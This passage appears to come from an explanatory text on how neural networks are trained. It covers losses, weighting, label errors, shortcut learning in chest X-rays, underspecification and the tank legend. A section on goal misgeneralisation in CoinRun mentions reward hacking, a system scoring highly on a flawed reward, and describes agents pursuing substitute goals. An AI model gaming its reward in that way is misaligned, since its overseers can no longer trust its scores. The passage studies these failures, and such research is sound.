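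Gans makes a more general argument, proving that under certain conditions, unweighted training followed by a threshold is at least as good as weighted training for every decision based on a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose 8% of patients have the illness, and unweighted training produces a network that puts half of the patients at 2% and half at 14%. The clinic flags the second half, at an expected cost of 0.52 per patient. If weighted training instead puts the two groups at 7% and 9% after conversion, neither reaches the 10% threshold, so the clinic flags nobody and the expected cost rises to 0.72. No other threshold does better, because the network no longer separates the patients well enough.

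One of those conditions, that weighting must reduce the value of extra information at every probability, depends on the overall scale of the weights. For weighted cross-entropy, it holds only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 1/9 satisfy it, but weights of 9 and 1 don't, although both pairs have the same ideal outputs and differ only in scale. Changing the scale has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the theorem can't settle the question without an agreed way to set the scale, and the experiments have to provide most of the evidence.

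Gans also notes that building the costs into the loss can work better because people may not use even an accurate probability well. In a 2023 study he cites, radiologists often overrode confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements, although they had been told the predictions were calibrated. If the network outputs a simple flag instead, its users do not have to weigh the probability against the costs themselves.

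In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) tested costs that vary from example to example. For instance, a mistake on a comment that all ten annotators call toxic costs more than one on a comment on which they split six to four. They measured the share of the total possible cost that each classifier incurred, over ten random seeds. Weighting the loss by these costs lowered the share from 4.16% to 3.55% for photographs of injured turkeys but raised it from 10.39% to 11.08% for photographs of plants. When they trained the whole plant network instead of only its last layer, weighting lowered the share from 9.34% to 8.77%. Weighting also helped on artificial data where the input nearly determined the cost. They suggest that weighting helps more when a network can better predict the costs from the input.

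For most uses, the better default is to train the model to predict probabilities and account for the seriousness of each kind of error afterwards. This also lets a clinic, for example, change how it weighs those errors without retraining the model.

### Experiments that change only the loss

Cross-entropy is the default loss for classification in widely used software. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, tested whether this default is justified. They replaced cross-entropy with squared error in published networks for language, speech and images. They kept the settings that earlier researchers had chosen for cross-entropy, except for the learning rate and, in tasks with 42 or more categories, the scale of the loss. They averaged each result over five random starts.

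Squared error did as well as cross-entropy or better on 22 of 28 tasks: 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech, which leaves 3 of 6 in images. Many of the margins were tiny, such as 94.0% accuracy against 93.9% on film reviews. Its largest lead in language was 73.2% against 69.4%, on a small set of paraphrases. On the biggest speech dataset, switching to squared error lowered one network's word error rate from 10.6% to 9.8% but raised another's from 9.2% to 9.4%. Cross-entropy had a clear advantage with one image network, EfficientNet. The experiment is old and measured accuracy, not the quality of the probabilities, but it undermines the belief that cross-entropy is plainly better for classification.

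Cross-entropy has some theoretical support. Gans shows that, at a fixed scale and under the conditions of his theorem, it rewards informative predictions more strongly than the Brier score does. He adds that rescaling the losses can overturn the comparison, and Hui and Belkin in effect rescaled by raising the learning rate.

Label smoothing and focal loss are two popular modifications of cross-entropy. Label smoothing is meant to reduce overconfidence by softening the targets. With two categories and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets 1 and 0 become 0.95 and 0.05. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability given to the correct category and γ (gamma) is a number the designer picks. With γ = 2, an example at q = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its usual loss, so training concentrates on the examples that the network still gets wrong. Both modifications change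 which predicted probabilities minimize the loss.

| Loss, with two categories | Ideal output when the true probability is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy or Brier score | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing of 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.31 |
| Cross-entropy weighted 9 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error on the probabilities | 0 |

A clinic that wants to flag patients whose true probability is above 0.1 would have to move its cutoff to 0.14 with label smoothing and to 0.31 with focal loss. With mean absolute error, the ideal output gives all the probability to the more likely category, so no cutoff can recover the risk. But real networks are often overconfident, and a loss whose ideal output is less extreme can partly offset that. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that focal loss improves calibration, with γ set to 5 for probabilities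 below 0.2 and to 3 otherwise.

In Kang and Mussmann's comparison, focal loss was the only method that did consistent and substantial harm. On the toxic comments, the cost share rose from 1.76% under plain cross-entropy to 5.13% at γ = 1 and 97.34% at γ = 2. They attribute this to focal loss giving less weight to clear-cut examples, which are the costly ones in their test. That can't be the whole explanation, because random guessing would score 50% and the ideal output of focal loss stays on the correct side of one half. A share of 97% suggests that optimisation failed or the set-up was faulty. Most of their models were linear classifiers on fixed features, so the result may not carry over to large networks trained end to end.

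Loss functions are hard to compare fairly. *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumour Classification* (2026) trains two of its six networks with focal loss, one with weighted cross-entropy and the rest with versions of plain cross-entropy. Learning rates and stopping rules also differ, so the study can't show how much the loss contributed to any difference in results. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares a new loss with five established ones and keeps the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and batches identical. This design is much cleaner, but shared settings can still put a loss at a disadvantage. Hui and Belkin found that a learning rate that suits cross-entropy can be too small for the Brier score.

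Training directly on the measure of interest isn't always best. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) trained models to predict how large an error another model would make, on twenty problems with tabular data. They trained some on the target measure, such as squared error, and others on a different measure, then converted those predictions back to the target. Models trained on a logistic measure, which levels off for very large errors, often predicted squared and absolute error better than models trained on those measures directly. This is probably because squared error is sensitive to outliers, and the largest errors are mostly due to chance.

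### Sums of several terms

Many losses are sums, such as L = L₁ + λL₂, where the designer picks the weight λ. The second term may penalise large network weights, overconfident outputs or, in centre loss, the distance between an example and the typical member of its class. *Transformers Meet Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025), a survey of networks that classify images with many colour bands, lists sums of up to four terms. These terms include cross-entropy, contrastive losses (which draw related examples together) and reconstruction losses (which score how well the network can rebuild its input).

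The effect of λ depends on whether the terms have the same ideal prediction. Cross-entropy and the Brier score do, so any positive mixture of them has it too, and the mixing weight in Cheng's model affects only how training gets there. When the terms have different ideal predictions, the designer's choice of λ also determines the ideal prediction of the mixture. For the outcomes 0, 0 and 10 again, adding λ times the absolute error to the squared error gives an ideal prediction of 3.33 − λ/6 for λ up to 20. This is the mean when λ is 0, 1.67 when λ is 10, and the median, 0, when λ is 20.

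The effect of λ also depends on the units. If someone records the outcomes as 0, 0 and 100 and keeps λ at 10, the ideal prediction is 31.67, or 3.17 in the old units instead of 1.67, because squared error grew a hundredfold and absolute error only tenfold. A value of λ copied from another project can therefore have a different effect even with the same formula. Hui and Belkin's speech experiments have a mild version of this problem. One of their networks trained on a weighted sum of cross-entropy and a second loss that aligns text with sound, and they replaced the cross-entropy without changing the second loss.

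The careful way to set a weight is to try several values and keep the one that does best on validation data, which the designer holds back from training. The number of training runs grows quickly, since trying five values for each of three weights takes 125 runs, and automated searches need runs too. Many designers skip the search. *FusionFM* (2025), on diagnosis from eye images, sets label smoothing to 0.1 because an earlier model did. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) reports that it "simply" chose 0.1. In the brain tumour study, two networks use focal loss with the same pair of constants, 0.25 and 2.

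Designers sometimes fix a weighting parameter in advance on principle. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each training example a weight of 1 + λc, where c is the cost of the failure, and sets λ to 2 without tuning it. A collision, with a cost of 25, then counts 51 times as much as an example with no cost. Fixing λ beforehand prevents designers from tuning it to make the reported results look good, but it doesn't explain why a collision should count 51 times as much rather than 26 times, as it would at λ = 1.

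Using a conventional default is sometimes reasonable. Its success on many tasks is weak evidence that it will work on the next, and a designer with little data may not be able to tell whether 0.1 or 0.2 works better. But a designer who adopts the default settles the fourth and fifth questions in the list before considering the first two.

### Checking the result

Designers need to check their choice of loss with a measure tied to the decision the network informs, because the training loss can fall even when they chose the wrong one. *StateComp* sets its thresholds on validation data, rather than assuming a cost ratio or that the network's outputs are true probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sorts common measures by how they weight different errors and handle class balance. Accuracy weights every mistake equally and uses the share of sick patients in the test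 data, which may be far from the share in a clinic.

The choice of measure can change which model looks best. On Kang and Mussmann's toxic-comment data, a model with an error rate of 5.3% had only 1.8% of the possible cost, because most of its mistakes were on comments the annotators disagreed about. Their cost measure ranked models in almost the same order as the error rate did. But its rank correlation with F2, a common score that puts extra weight on finding the rare class, was 0.02, so a designer who picked models by F2 would have learned almost nothing about that cost.

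Checking a probability is harder than checking a decision, since a single outcome doesn't reveal how likely it was. Cheng and colleagues therefore used a simulated robot whose moves fail at a known rate, so that they could calculate the true probability of a collision. Their model scored 0.750 on this test, where no predictor can beat 0.746 except by luck. But on the branching decisions that the product is for, it scored 0.818, while the larger hosted models scored between 0.837 and 0.968. The researchers also found that their own test had counted cut-off replies as wrong answers, which gave one rival a score of 0.208 on a task that it gets right 91% of the time.

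## What the error signal leaves undetermined

The gradient is computed only from the examples that the designer supplies. Once the network's outputs on those examples match their targets, the error signal is zero and the weights stop changing, whatever the network would do with other inputs. Usually, many weight settings give zero error on the examples. The one that training finds depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the learning rule and the data.

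### Two features that always appear together

Suppose a single linear unit is trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its first input is 1 if the lungs show signs of infection, and its second is 1 if the image has a text marker that one hospital adds. In the training data, every sick patient's image has both features and every healthy patient's image has neither. The target is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one.

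The unit's output for a sick patient is w₁ + w₂, so any two weights that add up to 1 bring the loss to zero. The delta rule changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1 for every sick patient, so both weights always change by the same amount. Training therefore determines their sum but doesn't change the difference between them.

| Training set-up | Final weights | Output for infected lungs, no marker | Output for healthy lungs, marker |
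|---|---|---|---|
| Weights start at 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weights start at 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights start at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights start at 0.5 and −0.5, and shrink by 0.2% after each step | about 0.5 and 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Weights start at 0 and 0, with the marker coded as 10 instead of 1 | 0.01 and 0.099 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

All five units fit the training images, the fourth almost exactly and the others perfectly. Only the second would be useful in a hospital without the marker. A training set-up's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In the last row, the bias favours the marker only because the designer recorded it on a larger scale. Adding a training image of infected lungs without the marker, with a target of 1, would make w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 the only perfect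 fit.

### The Dreyfus argument

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) drew a philosophical conclusion from this freedom. Hubert Dreyfus was already a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, and he and Stuart Dreyfus asked whether neural networks could succeed where hand-written rules had failed. Their argument has five steps, and they leave the fourth implicit.

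1. A network generalises if, after training on inputs that share an output, it gives that output to further inputs of the same type.
2. Any set of examples fits many definitions of "the same type".
3. The designer has one definition in mind and counts the network a success if its answers fit that one.
4. Training compares outputs with targets only on the examples, so it doesn't single out the designer's definition.
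5. When a trained network gives an unexpected output, one could therefore just as well say that it has followed a different definition all along as that it has failed to generalise.

To support the second step, they point to intelligence-test puzzles that ask how a sequence continues. The sequence 2, 4, 8 can continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two. Most people share a sense of which answer is simple and reasonable, and the tests rely on that shared sense.

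The second and fourth steps are correct, and the table above illustrates both on a small scale. As the fifth step states, the network need not have malfunctioned, but its answer is still wrong by the intended objective. Unlike a network that has merely memorised its examples, a network that follows some other definition makes mistakes with a pattern, as the last unit in the table does whenever the marker is missing. The designer can correct such a network with examples that separate its definition from the intended one.

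They conclude from the argument that a network will generalise as people do only if it matches the human brain in its size, structure and starting connections, and even in how it is socialised. This is much too strong. The network only has to prefer the same definition as the designer, and in the X-ray example one well-chosen image is enough. It does follow that something besides the loss has to supply the preference.

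They also write that even tens of thousands of training cases don't fix the weights of a large network, so two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new inputs. Experiments can test this prediction. If no two networks generalise alike, there is little reason to trust any one of them.

### The tank story

Their illustration has become one of the best-known stories in the field. In the early days of the perceptron, the army decided to train a network to recognise tanks partly hidden behind trees. The researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks and trained the network to tell the two sets apart. It succeeded even on photographs from each set that they had kept out of training, but it failed completely on a new batch. Someone then noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had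 learned to detect shadows.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus call the tank story a "legend", though Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he retold it in a book the same year. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions from several decades and finds that almost every detail varies. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the sun shines on the tanks in some versions and on the empty woods in others. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, blamed two rolls of film that someone had developed differently. No version cites a report of the experiment.

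The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network that could detect tanks in pictures, and that afterwards he had suggested the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He does not mention any test of this suggestion in the email.

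Laveen Kanal recalled working on a real tank project at about that time, at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. He wrote that the method did well enough on aerial photographs for the army to classify the final reports. The researchers also removed overall brightness from their images, so their system probably couldn't have made the mistake in the story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* conjectures that Fredkin's question was about this project and was later retold as fact. The story therefore illustrates the argument well but isn't evidence for it.

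### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Medical imaging has examples of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not where people want to use the network. In 2020, researchers reported several systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined such systems with tools that show which parts of an image drive a prediction. They found that the systems relied on confounding features instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* lists text markers and artifacts at the image border among those features.

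The shortcuts available to a network can depend on who assembled its training data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID X-rays with networks built to pick up particular shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the positive images from the negative ones, other networks can use the shortcut too. COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, contained both the sharpness and the contrast shortcut. The three collections that medical professionals curated contained neither, though they may contain others that nobody tested for.

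Testing a network at a second hospital helps, but DeGrave and colleagues stress that the second hospital's images can contain the same shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) checked more directly by hiding the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and testing whether networks could classify what remained. Every network trained on the PadChest dataset scored above chance, however the images were masked. A network that can classify an X-ray without the relevant region has learned something other than the disease, but the regions left visible aren't always irrelevant. *RoentMod* notes that networks can estimate age, sex and body size from an X-ray, and that tubes and pacemakers also hint at a patient's condition.

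### Fitting labels that mean nothing

These networks found a pattern that was present in their data, but full-size networks can also fit data that contain no pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed this with CIFAR10, a set of images in ten categories. The researchers replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings.

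| Network | Weights | Training and test accuracy, true labels | Training and test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% and 85.75% | 100% and 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% and 76.07% | 99.82% and 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% and 50.51% | 99.34% and 10.61% |

Guessing among ten categories is right 10% of the time. The networks had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with true ones. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The small Inception network could also fit images made of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 1,000 examples of ten numbers, that is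 2,010 weights.

As in the delta-rule example, the error signal worked just as well with arbitrary targets. Low training loss therefore can't explain good performance on new images. The small Inception network could have memorised the true labels too, yet it classified 86% of new images correctly.

Part of the preference must come from the learning rule itself, because the network reached 86% without regularisation, the usual explanation. Regularisation covers techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as shrinking the weights during training, and two common ones together raised the figure only to 89%. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear models, gradient descent settles on a solution with small weights. The first row of the X-ray table is an example, since 0.5 and 0.5 have the smallest sum of squares of any two weights that add up to 1. They concede that this doesn't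 explain why some architectures generalise better than others.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then retrained them on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, so the networks had learned something about the images even though the labels carried no information. It sometimes hurt, because the later layers had specialised in the random task. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the observation that such networks generalise well although the set of functions they can learn isn't simple, which is still not fully explained.

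### Underspecification

Designers usually guard against memorisation by testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data. This detects networks trained on random labels, but it can't distinguish networks that do equally well on held-out data and behave differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many networks with about the same held-out performance.

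One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data reveal only that difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 days fits as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2 days. The infected share of the population peaks at 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the second. More data from the same early weeks would not help, so the forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

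To test for the same problem in large networks, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested every model on ordinary images, corrupted images, and ObjectNet, a set of images showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

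| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, accuracy | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images, accuracy | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Images with altered contrast, accuracy | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet, accuracy | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Ordinary images, two copies disagree | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| ObjectNet, two copies disagree | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations between copies, in percentage points. The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted how well it handled corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, average accuracy varied little, although two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for half of the images. The prediction by Dreyfus and Dreyfus was therefore partly right. Networks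 that agree on familiar inputs do diverge on unfamiliar ones, but not completely, since the two copies agreed on the other half of the ObjectNet images despite having hundreds of categories to choose from.

Networks that perform equally well on a standard test can still differ in ways that matter to the people they serve. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. In sentences about professions, however, the correlation between a model's gender associations and the share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The performance of ten copies of an eye disease classifier also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The evidence for a similar effect across skin types was weaker, and D'Amour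 and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data favour the wrong feature. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink may reflect information that the doctor had and the photograph otherwise lacks, in which case the most accurate predictor on those data has to use it. The loss then determines the answer, but that answer is wrong for the clinic, and neither changing the seed nor adding more data of the same kind will fix it. When the procedure is underspecified, a network with the right preference is among the possible results, but the designer needs a further test to recognise it.

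### The right reward and the wrong goal

The same gap appears in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system still acts capably under new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than what the reward measures. The reward is correct in these cases, unlike in reward hacking, where a system scores highly on a reward that is wrong.

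Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

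Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards on every training level, so the reward did not favor either. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials, which fits a habit of moving right better than one of seeking the wall. The agent also has a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So although the two parts were trained together on the same reward, they learned different substitutes for the coin.

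A maze experiment removed the difference in position. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, and when it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not make colour matter more than shape, so the preference came from the agent's inductive bias. In a third game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, which used up keys. After training on levels with few keys, they collected far more keys than they needed on levels with many. Agents can therefore learn a substitute goal that does not match the reward perfectly in training.

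Langosco and colleagues propose a test for whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. They compare two explanations of its behaviour, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed routine without a goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation makes its behaviour more probable than the second does. On a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit for an agent that reliably went to the old location of its target, and 7% for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The test makes precise the choice that Dreyfus and Dreyfus left open, between a different definition and a plain failure. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is not practical for large environments, so for CoinRun the goal has to be inferred from experiments like the one with the wall.

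The training levels are as much a part of the training rule as the reward, so the designer of CoinRun can fairly be said to have got something wrong in choosing them. The remedy is to vary the levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with the coin at the end generalised correctly, but that agent kept learning in the new levels, without rewards, so its success depended on information that the original agents never had. The designer of a game can list the ways in which the coin might not be at the end of the level, but nobody can list all the equivalent cases for a system with many uses.

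### Whether larger networks close the gap

A common reply to these results is that large pretrained networks usually generalise much as people expect. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern image classifier would be unlikely to detect sunshine instead of tanks. Designers routinely brighten, darken and crop training images at random, so overall brightness stops predicting the label. They also tend to start from a network that has already learned to sort varied images into many categories, a task for which no single cue such as brightness is enough. These methods work less well when the misleading cue is a text marker on an X-ray, because the marker, like a tank, is made of edges and shapes.

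The BiT results partly support the reply. BiT was twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, and its copies disagreed about half as often. But on images with altered contrast, its accuracy varied more between copies. All 30 copies also started from the same pretrained weights, so they can't show how far separately pretrained networks would diverge. The BERT experiment included five separate pretraining runs, and gender associations differed systematically between them. These studies date from 2020, and BERT had only 340 million weights, so they don't show how much the largest current models vary.

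Pretraining helps mainly because it adds a vast number of examples that separate one definition of "the same type" from another. Dreyfus and Dreyfus came close to anticipating this. They argued that human experts who have met different cases still usually agree because similar early training gives their brains similar connections before experience alters them. They thought this early training had to consist of explicit concepts and rules, which pretraining doesn't require. The success of pretrained networks therefore counts against their claim that a network must resemble the brain, but it supports their view that a shared background makes learners generalise alike.

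Another reply is that separately trained networks may converge on similar internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce in their hidden units. If they do, the random seed should matter less as networks improve. But networks with similar representations can still behave differently. The eye-disease classifiers all began from one pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the final stage, yet they performed differently on images from the new camera. In the X-ray example, too, the first four units receive the same two inputs and differ only in how they weigh them. Convergence also wouldn't make networks do what the designer intended. If they all relied on the hospital's marker, they would miss the same patients.

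## Where the target's value comes from

The X-ray example was resolved by one extra image, which showed infected lungs without the hospital's marker and had a target of 1. That target was correct because the designer had decided that the target should record pneumonia and this patient had pneumonia. "Who supplies the target?" combines the question of who decides what the target should record with the question of what determines its value in each case.

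The rule is the procedure that gives a target for every training input, and whoever could have chosen a different procedure sets the rule. The source of the value is whatever could have changed an input's target without a change in the procedure. For example, if the target is a radiologist's reading of an image, a second radiologist who reads the image differently would change the value, while a designer who decides to record the patient's age instead would change the rule.

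| Kind of target | Who fixes the rule | What fixes the value in each case |
|---|---|---|
| A number chosen by hand, as in the delta-rule example | The designer | The designer |
| A human label | The designer, who writes the categories and instructions | The annotator's judgement |
| A hidden part of the data, such as the next word | The designer, who picks the corpus and what to hide | The text or image itself |
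| An effect in the world | The designer, who names the effect | The physical system that turns actions into effects |
| Another network's output | The designer, who picks that network and the inputs | The other network's weights |
| The network's own output on a second view of the input | The designer, who picks the views | The network's current weights |

In every row, a designer fixes the rule that sets the target's value. The rows differ in how much that value depends on anything outside the designer and the network. Evolved teaching signals are a separate case, because their rule does not come from a designer.

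### Human labels

Annotators make mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the rate of label errors in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged labels that looked improbable given a trained network's predictions, and five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag. They also cover only test sets, so the rates in training sets may differ.

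The workers rejected 2,916 of the 50,000 labels in ImageNet's validation set. For 1,428 of these, most workers agreed on the label that the program proposed instead. For another 597, they said both the original and the proposed label applied. These images have no single correct label, so the fault lies in the rule that allows only one.

The effect of label errors on training depends on their pattern. If annotators flip a yes-or-no label at random 10% of the time, the ideal output under cross-entropy for an example that is certainly a yes falls from 1 to 0.9. The decision stays the same, and enough data will average out the noise. But if annotators consistently mistake one kind of animal for another, the ideal output is the wrong animal, and more labels from the same people won't fix this. Northcutt and colleagues found mostly systematic errors. On the mislabelled examples, larger networks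 matched the original labels better than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels worse. Correcting the test sets did not change the ranking of models, but on ImageNet a small network would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled examples rose by 6%.

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic. If the designer trains on single annotators' labels, the ideal output is 0.6. If three annotators vote and the designer keeps the majority label, the ideal output is 0.65, and it approaches 1 as more people vote. Only the designer's rule for combining opinions differs between these cases. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public datasets of human preferences, which developers use to build rewards, either have one annotator per item or reduce several annotators' labels to a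 consensus.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to separate annotators' mistakes from real differences of opinion. For 500 items, four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the same annotators reviewed the pooled answers without knowing whose they were. When the researchers defined an error as departing from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items, raising the chance from roughly 6% to 35%. Part of this link is built in, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the pattern of annotations. When they defined an error as rejecting one's own earlier answer, ambiguity lowered the odds by about a third, and annotators mostly stood by their own readings of ambiguous sentences.

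Chew and colleagues conclude that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than noise around one true label, but their figures support this only in part. In their model of who accepted whose answers, the variance between judges in strictness was 1.16 and the variance between items was 0.94. With only four annotators, this difference is weak evidence. If the conclusion holds for a task, collecting more labels and taking the majority won't recover a true answer, and the designer has to decide whose judgement the network should reproduce.

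### Parts of the data

A designer can avoid annotators by hiding part of the data and training the network to predict it. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) did this with words. A program wrote 10,000 short sentences from 29 words and joined them into one stream. At each step the network received one word and a copy of its previous hidden activity, which served as a form of memory, and the target was the next word. The stream did not mark where sentences ended, so the inputs "woman", "smash" and "plate" had the targets "smash", "plate" and "cat", the first word of the next sentence.

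Elman explains that the target should be the next item because copying the current one is trivial and needs no sensitivity to order. Some networks are nonetheless trained to reproduce their input, and *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999) places them on the border between supervised and unsupervised learning. They learn something useful when a narrow middle layer forces them to compress the pattern, so in that case what they learn depends on the designer's choice of architecture as well as on the target.

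The next word in Elman's stream was only partly predictable, so the error could not reach zero. After six passes through the stream, the error was 0.88 when measured against the words that actually followed, but 0.053 when measured against how often each possible word followed, which shows that the network had roughly learned those frequencies. Each word's input code was arbitrary, with no information about its meaning or grammar. Yet when Elman averaged the hidden activity that each word produced and grouped the results by similarity, nouns separated from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones and humans from animals, even though the training targets did not include these categories.

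Today's language models learn the same way at a much larger scale. They predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, at every position in their training text, with cross-entropy as the loss. Masked prediction, which BERT used, hides a small share of the tokens in a passage and trains the network to restore them from the text on both sides. In "The dog barked at the postman", the target "dog" is the same under both rules. Next-token prediction gives the network only "The" as context, so the ideal prediction spreads a little probability over thousands of words, while masked prediction also provides "barked at the postman", so the ideal prediction puts most of the probability on "dog".

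These targets can't be mislabelled, since the target is by definition whatever word comes next, but they can still make a statement false. If a page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the target after "the capital of Australia is" will be "Sydney" each time that page appears. A designer who wants the targets to be true has to ensure that some other way, for instance by choosing other pages.

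### Effects in the world

Sometimes the designer knows what should happen but not what the network should output to make it happen. In Reed and Marks's example of throwing a basketball, nobody can list the right movement of every muscle, but anyone can see the ball bounce off the rim. *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) showed how to train a network when an unknown system turns its actions into outcomes, and Jordan and Rumelhart developed the idea further in 1992. This is called learning with a distal teacher, because the target applies to a distant effect of the output.

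The alternative of trying many actions, recording their effects and training a network to go from effect to action fails when several actions have the same effect. For example, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow bent up or down. A network trained with squared error outputs the mean of the two, a straight elbow, which puts the hand somewhere else.

Jordan and Rumelhart's solution uses two networks, a controller that chooses an action and a forward model that predicts the action's effect. In the simplest case, the controller's input is the distance t at which a ball should land, and its output is a push u = wt. The ball lands at y = 3u, but the factor of 3 is not available to the designer or the network. The forward model predicts ŷ = vu. Let t = 2 metres, w = 0.25, v = 1 and the learning rate be 0.05.

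1. The controller outputs a push of 0.5, and the ball lands at 1.5 metres.
2. The forward model had predicted 0.5 metres. Its error, y − ŷ, is 1, so the delta rule raises v by 0.05 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.025.
3. The throw fell short of the target by t − y = 0.5. Passing this error back through the forward model, with v at its old value of 1, gives the push an error signal of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
4. The controller's weight rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.05, to 0.3. The next push is 0.6, and the ball lands at 1.8 metres.

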